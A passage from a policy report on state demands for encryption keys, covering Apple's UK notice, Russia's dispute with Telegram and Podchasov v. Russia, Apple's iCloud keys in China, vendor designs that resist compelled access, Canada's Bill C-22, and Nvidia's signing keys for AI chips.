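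The other question is whether the government can use notices to regulate the security that a company offers its customers. The 2016 Act helps the government, because it lets ministers make regulations about "the security of any postal or telecommunications services". But the obligations in the 2018 regulations are more limited. They cover removing protection and keeping the interception system secure, and none of them plainly lets a minister decide how well a company may protect its customers. If the notice forbids Apple to offer ADP, the government will probably have to argue that a duty to be able to remove encryption includes a duty not to offer encryption that the company cannot remove.

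Apple also argues that the notice interferes with rights under the European Convention on Human Rights more than its aim requires. That argument depends on facts that are still secret, such as how many people the notice affects and what the authorities would lose without it.

The campaign groups are challenging the whole system of notices as well as its use against Apple. Privacy International disputes that the system is lawful or necessary, and objects to its secrecy. Liberty (2026) says the government can use notices to demand a backdoor to people's bank details, health records, photos and private conversations. The groups can also argue, perhaps more easily than Apple, that the customers who lose protection are not told and have no chance to object.

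The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Two days after the November judgment, new customers in Britain still could not turn on ADP, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

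## Key demands by Russia and China

Russian law requires a messaging service to give the Federal Security Service (FSB), the domestic security agency, the means to decrypt messages, whereas British regulations let a company remove its own encryption when officials present a warrant. Telegram refused to comply with the Russian requirement in 2017, and Russia tried to block the app. Apple, by contrast, moved the keys to its Chinese customers' iCloud data into China so that it could keep offering iCloud there.

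### The FSB's order to Telegram

In 2014 Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, sold his stake in VKontakte, a Russian social network he had started, after refusing to give the FSB information on political activists, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Telegram was a London company when the FSB approached it in 2017.

The FSB relied on amendments from July 2016, often called the Yarovaya law. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) sets out their requirements. A messaging service must store the contents of all communications in Russia for six months, and the data about them for a year. It must also give the FSB any information needed to decrypt them. Other rules require equipment that gives the FSB round-the-clock remote access to the service's systems. If a service complied with all these rules, the FSB would already have the stored messages and would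 lack only the keys to the encrypted ones.

These duties applied to services on an official register. Roskomnadzor, the state media regulator, threatened to block Telegram unless it joined, and Durov agreed on 28 June 2017. The FSB's order was dated two weeks later. *Telegram Messenger LLP and Telegram Messenger Inc. v. Russia* (2020), a European Court of Human Rights statement of facts based on the company's account, describes the order, which listed six phone numbers linked to Telegram accounts and the reference numbers of six court decisions that the FSB never showed to the company. The order demanded network addresses and enough "data relating to the (encryption) keys" to decode the six users' communications. Telegram had to email this information to the FSB by 19 July but did not receive the order until 21 July. Journalists later found that two of the phone numbers belonged to suspects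 in the St Petersburg metro bombing of April 2017.

### Why Telegram said it could not comply

In Telegram's ordinary "cloud chats", the app encrypts messages between the user and Telegram's servers. In "secret chats", which are end-to-end encrypted, the two users' devices agree on a key that Telegram never receives. Telegram told the Russian courts that all six users had turned on secret chats, so it had no keys to give. To obtain them, it would have to build a backdoor into the app, which would weaken the encryption for everyone.

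That is a good answer for secret chats, but it does not cover any cloud chats the six people may have had, because Telegram's own servers take part in encrypting those. For cloud chats, Telegram objected instead that the order did not let it supply the contents of the suspects' messages and required technical data that might open other people's messages too. Levison had made a similar point when he offered to collect one customer's metadata himself.

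A Moscow judge fined Telegram 800,000 roubles, about $14,000, on 16 October 2017, at a hearing that neither side attended. Telegram appealed and asked the court to hear a technical expert, question the FSB officer who had signed the order and obtain the six court decisions. The appeal judge refused every request and upheld the fine in December.

Telegram also challenged the FSB's rules on requesting keys, and the Supreme Court ruled against it on 20 March 2018. Roskomnadzor then gave it 15 days to supply the keys. The Moscow Times (2018) quoted an FSB representative as saying the agency did not need a court order to obtain messages sent through apps, although its own order had cited six court decisions. On appeal, the Supreme Court held that keys fall outside the constitution's protection of private correspondence, The Moscow Times reported. In the Lavabit case, the American government had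 also described keys in the way its own law required, but it argued almost the reverse because its statute covered only information about a customer.

On 13 April 2018 the Taganskiy District Court in Moscow ordered the immediate blocking of Telegram. It rejected Telegram's claim that it could not supply the decoding data, reasoning that a company offering encrypted messaging has a duty to be able to do so. On that reading, no registered service may offer end-to-end encryption, so the order to hand over keys was in effect also an order to maintain the ability to decrypt messages.

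### The block of 2018 and its end in 2020

Roskomnadzor began blocking Telegram on 16 April. Within a week it had cut off about 20 million internet addresses, including many at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud services it believed people were using to get around the block. Many unrelated services became unreachable (Verfassungsblog, 2024). Telegram stayed available to most people who wanted it. The Carnegie Endowment explains that some network operators did not yet have deep packet inspection, equipment that can recognise an app from its traffic, and that address-based blocks were easy to evade.

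Roskomnadzor, the Russian regulator, lifted its ban on Telegram on 18 June 2020. Meduza's *Telegram’s abandoned legal battle* (2025) reports that in the weeks before, officials in Moscow were using Telegram to publish coronavirus information, and members of parliament had proposed a bill to unblock it. Durov wrote that Telegram had become better at countering terrorism, and Roskomnadzor welcomed his "expressed readiness" to counter it. Neither side mentioned keys, and the court's blocking order stayed in force.

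Telegram probably never supplied any keys. In February 2026 the FSB was still complaining that the company had refused, according to The Moscow Times' *FSB Investigating Telegram Founder Pavel Durov on Terrorism Allegations* (2026).

### *Podchasov v. Russia*

Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the FSB's order together with 34 other people. The Moscow courts dismissed the case, holding that the order did not affect the plaintiffs. He then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled on 13 February 2024 that the Russian law violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right to respect for private life and correspondence.

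Russia argued that the FSB had asked only for the keys of six suspects, with a court's approval, so nobody else was affected. It added that terrorists had used secret chats to coordinate the St Petersburg bombing and another attack, which the authorities prevented. Podchasov replied that Telegram could not decrypt chosen users' secret chats without weakening the encryption for all users. Privacy International and the European Information Society Institute intervened in the case and supported him.

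The judges accepted Podchasov's technical claim, largely because Russia offered nothing to refute it. They then weighed the harm to other users against the needs of investigators. A backdoor would make general surveillance technically possible, and criminals might exploit it. Police also had alternatives, such as examining seized devices while they are running or using flaws in a suspect's software. The judges concluded that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages "risks amounting to a requirement" to weaken encryption for all users, and that this is disproportionate.

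The weak point is Privacy International's claim that Telegram could comply only through a software update that reached every user. The FBI's proposed software for Farook's iPhone would have run on one device, and Hushmail's chief technology officer said his company could send an altered program to one customer. Targeting one user would be harder for Telegram, because most people get the app from Apple's or Google's store, which normally gives everyone the same version. Telegram could still write an update that copied keys only from listed accounts. The extra code would be on every phone, where someone might misuse it, but that is less dangerous than breaking everyone's encryption. A government that presented this evidence might persuade the judges to reconsider, especially since they wrote that the measures "allegedly" could not be limited to individuals.

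The ruling on decryption also covers only secret chats (EU Law Analysis, 2024). It leaves open whether a state may demand keys from a company that holds them, as Lavabit did.

The part of the judgment about showing court authorisation may matter more for such keys. Russian agencies did not have to show the company a court's authorisation before reading stored messages, and they had the technical means to read them without authorisation. The judges called the duty to show it "an important safeguard against abuse". They were discussing remote access to stored data, but an agency with its own copy of a key can bypass the company in the same way.

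### Whom the judgment binds

The judgment binds Russia, but the Russian authorities no longer recognise the Court's jurisdiction and will not comply. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention on 16 September 2022, and the Court could hear the case only because the events took place before then. The Court awarded Podchasov none of the €10,000 he had asked for because it considered the finding in his favour sufficient.

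A ruling against Russia does not formally bind the 46 states still in the Convention, but they can expect the Court to reason the same way about their own laws. British courts must take its judgments into account, so *Podchasov* is useful to Apple and the campaign groups before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The British government can answer that a Judicial Commissioner approves each notice, and that a company must remove encryption only where this is reasonably practicable. But a judge's approval does little to reduce the harm to other customers, which was the Court's main objection.

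The European Court of Human Rights applied the ruling again in July 2024, when it found that Russia's demand for Telegram's keys had violated the rights of 26 more applicants and ordered compensation, Meduza reported. The applicants included Yulia Navalnaya, as the widow of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Verfassungsblog had expected Telegram's own complaint to rely heavily on *Podchasov*. But according to *Telegram Messenger LLP and Telegram Messenger Inc. v. Russia* (2025), the company stopped answering the Court's letters in 2022, and the judges struck out its case in April 2025.

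Outside the Russian cases, the judgment has been used mainly in policy debates. The Global Encryption Coalition, which campaigns for strong encryption, says the judgment "unequivocally" confirms that forcing companies to weaken end-to-end encryption violates privacy, which is firmer than the judges' own wording. The law firm Fieldfisher wrote more cautiously that the judgment "could have profound implications" for governments seeking access to end-to-end encrypted messages.

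### Russia blocks Telegram again

Russia's second attempt to block Telegram has worked much better than the first. Roskomnadzor stopped voice and video calls in August 2025 and slowed downloads in February 2026. In early April, only about 5% of attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN (a service that disguises where traffic is going) succeeded, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research institute OSW. Telegram had more than 94 million Russian users in the first quarter. Many can still reach it through VPNs, which OSW estimates at least 40% of Russians use.

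Russia's dispute with Telegram now extends beyond keys. On 29 July 2026 the FSB announced that Durov faced charges of aiding terrorism. Russia accuses Telegram of refusing to delete channels that Ukrainian intelligence services use to prepare attacks, according to Meduza's *Russia accuses Telegram founder Pavel Durov of aiding terrorism* (2026). Within two days, Russia had also designated him a "terrorist" and "extremist", according to RFE/RL. Telegram received another fine in Moscow in November, of 3.8 million roubles, according to Nakanune.RU's *Telegram оштрафован на 3,8 миллиона* (2026).

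### Apple moves its iCloud keys to China

China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in June 2017, requires companies that run important information systems to store personal data collected in China inside the country. Apple said it had argued unsuccessfully against applying such rules to iCloud. On 28 February 2018 it transferred its Chinese customers' accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the government of Guizhou province. The keys needed to unlock the accounts moved too, according to MacRumors (2018). Customers who objected could close their accounts or choose another country for them. That July, GCBD moved the data to servers run by state-owned China Telecom, MacRumors reported.

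Moving the iCloud files would have mattered little by itself. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple in China* (2018), a blog post on the transfer, notes that Apple already kept most of these files with outside companies such as Amazon and Google. Those companies could not read the files without Apple's keys, so customers' privacy depended on who could access the keys.

Apple maintained that it still controlled the keys. In January 2018, it told customers that its encryption would stay the same and that it would not build a backdoor for any third party (Reisinger, 2018, *Here's When Apple Will Hand Over Chinese iCloud Data*). Its chief executive, Tim Cook, told Vice News that the keys "are ours" (quoted in *Apple Abandons Its Own Core Values to Sell Phones in China*, The Western Journal).

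Three New York Times reporters, Nicas, Zhong and Wakabayashi (2021), in *A Hard Bargain for Apple in China*, gave a very different picture. They had internal Apple documents and had interviewed 17 current and former employees and four security experts. They found that:

- Chinese state employees physically managed the computers;
- the keys were in the same data centres as the data they unlocked;
- Apple had given up the encryption technology it used elsewhere, because China would not allow it.

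Apple wanted to keep the keys in the United States, but Chinese officials insisted on having them in China, according to MacRumors' summary of the investigation, *Apple's Security Compromises in China Outlined in New Report* (2021). Apple had also changed its user agreement to make GCBD the legal owner of the customers' data (Fortune, 2021). Chinese officials can therefore demand a customer's files from a Chinese company.

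Cook's statement and the newspaper's findings can both be true. Apple may own the keys and run the software that uses them while others maintain the machines. But physical access makes it much easier to copy a key or use it unnoticed, and Apple's staff in California might never find out. It is not publicly known whether Chinese officials have done either. The 2021 investigation remains the most detailed account of the arrangement. In 2025 Chinese regulators raised the opposite concern about a foreign vendor, questioning the chip designer Nvidia about possible backdoors in its products.

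### A demand for keys and a condition of doing business

China has also considered asking for keys directly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a draft counterterrorism law appeared to require companies to install backdoors and report their encryption keys, and the United States objected in March 2015. The Cybersecurity Law also contains a decryption provision, which Chinese media have compared with the British and Australian laws. The known pressure on Apple, though, came from storage rules. Apple had to store the data in China to keep offering iCloud there, and after negotiation it moved the keys there too.

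This method is harder to resist than an order like the FSB's. Durov could publish the FSB's paperwork, and both Telegram and its users could sue over it. The users' complaints led to the Strasbourg judgments against Russia. Apple has never reported receiving an order for the keys, so it had no similar decision to challenge. No gag order was needed because the move was public. The move also affected every customer with a Chinese account from the first day, whereas the FSB had named six suspects.

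Apple had more to lose than Telegram. Telegram was based abroad, faced a fine of $14,000 and could keep serving Russians despite the block. Apple makes and sells its devices in China. It said that closing iCloud there would have left its customers with less privacy and security. This is plausible if those customers would have switched to Chinese services, but staying was also much better for Apple's business.

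Russia's strongest sanction was also exclusion from the market, which it could not enforce in 2018. Now that it largely can, it is steering people towards Max, a state-backed messaging app that The Record describes as modelled on China's WeChat. Every smartphone and tablet sold in Russia must have Max installed, according to bne IntelliNews' *Move to block Telegram is a major escalation of Russia's digital crackdown*. More than 107 million users have registered, but OSW reports that they limit their use of the app because of its surveillance features.

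## How companies make themselves unable to comply

Telegram told the Russian courts that it had no keys to its users' secret chats. Lavabit and Apple were able to do what the government wanted, but disputed whether they had to. Vendors have since adopted designs that make such orders less effective or completely ineffective. Most of these designs also protect customers against thieves and dishonest employees, so a vendor has reasons to use them even if it never receives an order.

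### Forward secrecy

In older forms of TLS, the customer's computer chose a key for the connection, encrypted it with the server's public key and sent it to the server. Anyone with a copy of the server's private key could therefore decrypt recorded traffic.

Forward secrecy replaces that step with a method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976. The two sides work out the same key without sending it. Suppose they use p = 23 and g = 5, which anyone may know. As with the toy RSA keys, each calculation keeps only the remainder, this time after division by 23.

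1. The server picks a secret number, 3, and computes 5³ = 125, which leaves 10. It signs the 10 with its TLS key and sends it.
2. The customer's computer checks the signature, picks its own secret, 7, and computes 5⁷ = 78,125. It sends the remainder, 17.
3. The server raises 17 to its secret number: 17³ = 4,913, which leaves 14.
4. The customer's computer does the same with 10: 10⁷ = 10,000,000, which also leaves 14.

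Both sides have computed 5 to the power 3 × 7, so they now share the key 14, which never crossed the network. When the connection ends, they delete 3, 7 and 14.

An agent who recorded the exchange has only 10 and 17. To compute 14 from them, he needs one of the two secret numbers. He could find one here by trying every power of 5, but real systems use numbers so large that no existing computer could finish the search. Seizing the TLS key later wouldn't help him decrypt the recording, because the server used that key only to sign the 10.

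The key does let him impersonate the server from then on. He can intercept a new connection, pick his own secret number, say 9, and send the customer 11, the remainder of 5⁹, with a valid signature. The customer's computer then agrees on an encryption key with him. He opens a second connection to the real server and reads the messages as he relays them.

Forward secrecy therefore makes a surrendered key much less useful, though it does not prevent the surrender. Because the FBI could not tell from outside which Lavabit connection belonged to its target, forward secrecy would have forced it to impersonate the company to every customer for as long as the order lasted. That is hard to reconcile with a statute that calls for little interference with the service.

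The state can respond by ordering the vendor to save each connection key, or the messages themselves. Russia's storage rules already require vendors to save messages, so forward secrecy there doesn't protect any message the service itself can read. Well-funded attackers can also store encrypted traffic until they have a quantum computer able to break it, according to Apple's security guide of January 2026. Apple has added methods meant to resist such a computer, including to TLS in iOS 26, but they work only when the server also supports them.

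### Data keys tied to the phone's software

In 2016 Apple could still replace the software that counted passcode guesses on a locked iPhone. Two days after Magistrate Judge Pym's order, Benlog's *On Apple and the FBI* (2016) predicted that Apple would give up this ability by making the most sensitive software accept an update only if the owner unlocked the phone first or the update wiped the data.

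Google's Pixel 2 phone has a security chip that checks the owner's password, limits the rate of guessing, and will not accept new firmware without the correct password. A technician can force an update, for instance to refurbish a returned phone, but that destroys the secrets needed to decrypt the data. Willden (2018), in *Insider attack resistance*, explained that even when signing keys are locked away, the people with access to them can be coerced, which is a risk to those employees as well as to customers. When a user of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, asked what would happen if a government coerced its developers, someone on the GrapheneOS forum pointed to the same password requirement for firmware updates.

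Apple's guide describes a different method, called Sealed Key Protection, for iPhones with its A11 chip or later:

1. As the phone starts, its hardware measures the software, which means taking a hash of each important part.
2. The hardware derives a key from those measurements, so different software produces a different key.
3. That key unlocks a second one, which the phone needs, together with the passcode and the secret fused into its chip, to reach the owner's files.
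4. If anyone has changed the software, the third step fails and the files stay encrypted, even if Apple signed the change.

A genuine update changes the measurements too, so before installing one, the phone locks a copy of the second key to the measurements the new version should produce. It also prompts for the owner's passcode when they start a wireless update.

Apple has also moved the guess counter out of reach. In devices released since autumn 2020, a separate storage component with unchangeable start-up code keeps the count. It adds one before it checks a passcode, and erases the material needed to decrypt the data once the count passes the limit, which is ten on an iPhone. Ten guesses at a random six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If these parts work as Apple describes, an order like Pym's or even the signing key itself would gain the FBI very little against a recent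 iPhone.

This protection only covers phones that their owners no longer have. A suspect who still uses his phone may install an altered update and enter the passcode himself, and Willden claimed only to protect lost or stolen devices. Hardware and software also have flaws, and an outside firm found a way into Farook's phone without Apple's help. A locked phone is also less secure if its owner has entered the passcode since it last restarted. By default, data from third-party apps then stays available to the system, so an intruder who can break in without restarting the phone may reach it. Since iOS 18.1, iPhones that stay locked for a long time restart themselves and discard the keys to that data.

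Benlog raised the question of whether the law would let Apple build phones this way. American prosecutors had accepted in the Lavabit case that Levison could design his system as he liked, and Australian notices cannot stop a vendor from fixing a systemic weakness. Britain can delay a design change by requiring vendors to give notice of changes and to hold off on them during reviews. Timing therefore matters, because a vendor that receives an order after selling the phones may be unable to open them.

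### End-to-end encryption

The vendor of an end-to-end encrypted service does not have the keys to its customers' messages, so a government cannot read those messages by demanding that the vendor hand over keys or stored data.

Compelled signing still works because the vendor writes the app and could be made to sign a version that copies messages before encrypting them. The phone's defences would not help if the customer installed that version as a normal update. The vendor usually runs the directory where each phone looks up its contacts' public keys, too. A state could order it to add an investigator's key to a conversation, so that the sender's phone encrypts an extra copy for the police. In 2018, GCHQ's technical officials suggested silently adding a participant to chats. Researchers have designed public directories that let users check whether everyone sees the same keys, which would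 expose an entry made for one victim.

Even when messages are well encrypted, there is still a record of who contacted whom unless the vendor keeps none. Global News reported in June 2026 that Signal and several VPN companies had told Canadian lawmakers or the press that they do not normally keep users' network addresses or locations. Canada's Bill C-22 would counter this by allowing regulations that require providers to keep certain metadata for up to a year. States can also target the encryption itself, as the Moscow court did with Telegram and as Britain's regulations allow.

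### Splitting the signing key

A vendor can also split its signing key so that it cannot sign alone. In the toy RSA example, the private exponent was 3, and exponents that differ by 20 give the same result. The owner can therefore split 3 into two shares, 14 and 9, which add up to 23. To sign the message 2, one holder computes 2¹⁴ and sends the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. The other does the same with 2⁹ and sends 17. The product of 16 and 17 is 272, which leaves a remainder of 8 after division by 33, the same signature that the whole key produced. Neither holder reveals a share to the other.

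More elaborate mathematics lets any three of five holders sign together. A simpler way to get the same effect is to have the device carry five public keys and require three signatures. There are ten possible groups of three, but a state needs only one of those groups to sign.

| Holders one state can compel | Can it force a signature? | Can it prevent any signature? |
|---|---|---|
| One | No | No, because four remain |
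| Two | No | No, because three remain |
| Three or more | Yes | Yes, because at most two remain |

The last column matters because a state might want to delay a security fix, and a higher threshold makes that easier. If four of the five holders must sign, a state needs four of them to force a signature but only two to prevent one.

Having one holder in each of five countries probably wouldn't limit a state to controlling only one of them. Courts can pressure a foreign organisation that has staff or property within their reach, and governments help each other. American investigators, for example, obtained Hushmail's emails through a Canadian court. Holders in Britain, Canada and Australia would therefore give less protection than holders in three countries that seldom cooperate. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* noted that such schemes typically split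 trust among three to ten parties. At the time, Tor, an anonymity network, relied on a majority of nine servers to approve its list of relays, and the paper questioned whether such a small group was safe from states.

The holders must also be independent of the vendor. Princeton CITP noted that if a company divides the key among several of its own machines, the government still needs to coerce only that company. Independent holders give little more protection if they sign whatever the vendor sends. The government could compel the vendor alone, under a gag order, and the other holders would sign the altered file without knowing it had been altered.

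Used well, a split key prevents a state that can reach only two holders from obtaining the key or compelling a signature. The state could respond by ordering every holder it can reach to comply at once and asking allies to compel the others. A holder's own country could make this harder by forbidding the holder to sign for foreign governments. Australian law, for example, gives vendors a defence when a notice requires an act abroad that would be illegal there. A capability order covering the vendor's next product is harder to escape, because it could require the vendor to keep the ability to sign alone.

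### Public logs of signed software

Key holders who cannot judge a large program for themselves can still refuse to sign anything the vendor has not published. The vendor can also record a hash of every release in a public log that nobody can secretly rewrite. A special version for one customer must then either appear in the log, where researchers can ask what it is, or be missing from it.

Google already logged the system software for its Pixel phones, and it now also logs its Android apps released after 1 May 2026. According to Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust*, any attempt to deploy a "one-off" version will be detectable. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency* explains that publishing to the log is separate from signing, so a thief needs more than the signing key. *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post by davek from inside the Android team, lists secret court orders among the threats and argues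 that full logging makes covert distribution "infeasible".

A software log offers less protection when the police already have the phone, because somebody has to compare the phone's software with the log, and investigators will not do that for the suspect. *Contour* (2017) observed that if clients consult a log only after installation, altered software can disable the check. Princeton CITP described how the FBI could have defeated such a system in 2016 by forcing Apple to sign the software, coercing two log servers into signing false entries, and keeping the phone offline.

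To close this gap, the phone must reject software that arrives without proof of publication. *Contour* would use Bitcoin's public ledger to provide that proof. In witness cosigning, the phone requires signatures from a large group of independent witnesses as well as the vendor, so a state would gain nothing by coercing a handful of witnesses. A prototype collected more than 8,000 signatures in about two seconds and compressed them into a single signature of roughly 100 bytes. The witnesses might not recognise a backdoor, but they would notice two different files both labelled version 11.2.1, or a signed version that almost nobody had received.

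The state's better option is to put the extra code in everybody's version and have it act only on listed accounts. The log then looks normal, and researchers have to find the code itself, which is easier when the source code is published. Anyone can compile Signal's source and compare the result with the Android app, although davek says Apple makes this impossible for iPhone apps. For Linux, *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposed a log that guarantees that source code is available for every installed program. A test on two years of real updates found numerous anomalies, including missing source code.

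Logs protect only against secrecy. Apple published Pym's order the day she signed it, so the public would have learned nothing new about that demand from a log.

### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary, named after the birds that warned miners of gas, is a company's regular statement that it has received no secret demand. A gag order may stop the company from announcing a demand without stopping it from discontinuing the statement. SoftIron (2025) stated on 1 December 2025 that it had produced nothing in response to a secret subpoena and had built no backdoors for any government. It publishes the statement every quarter, so a missing one may suggest to customers that this has changed. Reddit's canary disappeared in spring 2016, prompting a discussion under Schneier's *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died* (2016).

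A canary blocks none of the three kinds of demand, and it is an unreliable way to warn users. If a company updates its canary quarterly, the warning may come three months late, and it doesn't reveal what the government demanded. A missed update may also mean only that the company forgot. EFF, which ran a project to track canaries, found them in formats from plain text to images. Some companies updated theirs daily, others did so once a year, and a few stopped altogether, which made automatic monitoring difficult.

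In Australia a warrant canary may be an offence, because the gag also covers denials of having received an order. Another government could order a company to keep publishing a statement that has become false. American courts would probably hesitate to allow that, because the First Amendment usually gives more protection against being forced to lie than against being ordered to stay silent. But a company that relied on this prediction could be held in contempt.

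### Leaving the market

Levison shut Lavabit down, and Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from Britain. Several companies threatened to leave Canada over Bill C-22. A Signal executive told a parliamentary committee that if the company had to choose between betraying its users and leaving, "we will leave". DuckDuckGo said it would remove its VPN service, NordVPN said it might withdraw from Canada, and Windscribe, which is based there, said it would move its headquarters. Global News reported that Apple and Google would not say what they would do.

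Threatening to leave a country is easier for Signal than it would be for Apple, which has devices to sell. Leaving also protects future messages better than past ones, since the company may still hold old data that a court can demand. And some governments, including Russia's, are content to see a foreign service leave.

By early June, the Canadian minister responsible for the bill had promised to clarify that it would not allow breaches of encryption, and lawmakers amended it that month. The companies' warnings may have contributed to this, but the duty to build capabilities stayed in the bill.

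### A duty written into law

The technical defences work because the vendor is free to choose its design, or because the state wants to act in secret. A law that openly requires vendors to be able to help removes that freedom and makes secrecy less important to the state.

The newest example is Bill C-22, which the Government of Canada (2026) says will require electronic service providers to "develop and maintain the technical capability" to supply data that investigators are legally authorised to have. Regulations would set duties for "core" providers, and the minister could order others to build particular capabilities. Those orders would be secret and need the intelligence commissioner's approval, but not a judicial warrant.

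The bill lets providers challenge demands that would create a "systemic vulnerability". In *Three Fixes for Lawful Access*, law professor Geist (2026) objected that the amended definition excludes risks relating only to people named in a warrant. Geist argued that providers could therefore still be ordered to build access into their systems, much the same problem as with Australia's exception for targeted weaknesses.

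On 3 December 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 13 against an amendment that would have barred the government from using this part of the bill to make providers decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection. Senator Tony Dean said the amendment would erode powers the police needed, and was also unnecessary because the bill did not touch end-to-end encryption. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) reports that when asked how it could be both, he answered, "I obviously believe it can".

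Dean's two claims can be reconciled, because the amendment would also have protected data for which the provider holds the keys. It could therefore have hindered the police even if the bill leaves end-to-end encryption alone. It is less clear whether the bill does leave it alone. Its decryption clause follows CALEA, the American wiretap law, under which a phone company does not have to decrypt what it cannot unlock. If the Canadian clause works the same way, it gives some protection to a service without keys. But Geist points out that the bill applies this language to messaging services, which Congress left out of CALEA, and a separate order to build a capability might still apply to a service that has no keys.

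The Senate passed the bill the same day by 58 votes to 6 and returned it to the House of Commons, so it is not yet law. The government opposes one of the Senate's changes, which would require ministers to be satisfied that every obligation they impose is necessary and proportionate.

A law of this kind can make it an offence for a vendor to be unable to help, where that inability was previously a defence. It can require the vendor to design its next product differently, and the vendor must then comply, persuade a court to strike down the requirement, or stop selling where the law applies. The law does not give the vendor a way to open phones whose keys already depend on their owners' passcodes, or to recover connection keys that both sides have deleted.

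## The keys that control AI chips and what a forced signature could do

AI companies train and run their largest models on graphics processors (GPUs), most of which Nvidia designs. These chips check signatures much as an iPhone does. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the Hopper and Blackwell generations run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. A government that can compel Nvidia to sign firmware can therefore change what a GPU does long after a customer has bought it.

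In this report, a chip governance key is any key whose holder can change, permit, stop or vouch for what an AI chip does after it is sold. Nvidia already holds several such keys.

### Nvidia's keys and the checks they support

The firmware signing key is the most powerful. When a GPU starts, its hardware checks the firmware's signature and then blocks changes to the firmware until the next reset.

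Each GPU also has a key of its own. According to Edgeless Systems, a security software company, Nvidia burns a unique private key into the fuses of every H100 (a Hopper GPU) during production and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The GPU uses this identity key for attestation, which means making a signed statement about its identity and the software it is running. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* describes how a customer checks such a statement:

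1. As the GPU starts, it takes a hash of its firmware.
2. The customer's software asks for evidence, and the GPU signs the hash with its identity key.
3. The software sends the evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares the hash with the values Nvidia has published for genuine firmware.
4. The service returns a signed verdict.

Customers can also do the comparison on their own computers, but the reference values still come from Nvidia. According to Intel, its own verification service forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and passes on Nvidia's result. The service therefore doesn't give customers an independent check.

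| Key | Who holds it | What the holder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Nvidia | Decide what firmware the GPUs will run |
| Identity key | Each GPU | Prove which GPU is answering, and sign the hash of its firmware |
| Certificate keys | Nvidia | Declare that an identity key belongs to a genuine GPU |
| Keys for reference values and verdicts | Nvidia | Declare a GPU's firmware good or bad |
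| Licence key | Nobody yet | Decide how long a chip keeps working |

The certificate keys may be kept in several places. For its network switches, Nvidia keeps one certificate key at its headquarters and uses others to certify devices at each factory. If Nvidia does the same for GPUs, a government with a factory on its territory might be able to seize a key that can certify counterfeit devices, though that key would not sign firmware.

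### Which controls exist and which are only proposals

No shipped GPU needs a licence to keep running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorted 20 ways of controlling AI chips by how soon they could work. Software that estimates a chip's location is close to ready, but off-switches and licences that the hardware enforces still need research. Most methods feasible now only monitor chips or rely on paperwork.

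Under offline licensing, the best-known proposal, a chip would receive a fixed allowance of computation and would stop or slow down severely once it had used up that allowance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which describes the idea as a pause button, expects that manufacturers would have to build the feature into future chips, probably under a law or treaty. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), the licence also has an expiry date, and the chip checks the licence locally without needing to contact anyone while it works. The paper concludes that the real governing authority is whoever holds the key that signs the licences, whether a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of representatives who must sign together.

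*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip, so that an owner could not remove the controls by disabling one circuit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to enforce agreed rules on how the chip is used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a stricter form of licensing, in which a verifier would have to sign each job before the chip would run it.

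All of these are years away, since new hardware takes years to design and longer to replace the chips already in use. They may also be easier to defeat than their designers hope. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) found that most makers of high-performance chips do not appear to have leading outside experts try to break their designs, a standard precaution for security hardware. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware after production, so one mistake could mean replacing millions of chips.

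### Nvidia's location checks

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software, which already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, lets customers verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

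Nvidia gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusing (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026). The service had previously been largely optional. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) quoted a sales executive at an American company with customers in Malaysia, who said the company would adopt the tool if that helped them get approved for GPUs. The checks are thus a condition of buying for foreign customers, much as storing data in China was a condition of Apple's business there.

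The customer installs a small open-source program that collects data on each GPU's condition and sends it to Nvidia. According to Nvidia, the program also obtains a signed attestation, but only from Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Hopper GPUs report without one. The program cannot change anything on the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted that Nvidia therefore could not use it to switch off smuggled GPUs, even if it found them in China.

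The evidence of location is weaker than the evidence of identity. Customers assign their machines to location groups by hand, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, so a dishonest customer can choose the wrong group. Reuters reported in 2025 that the software could also time messages between a customer's computers and Nvidia's servers. This timing would locate a GPU about as precisely as ordinary internet geolocation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns*.

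Smugglers are also unlikely to install the program. The checks can still expose them if someone compares the GPUs that report in with those Nvidia has sold and asks customers about any that are missing.

### What CSET found about tracking chips

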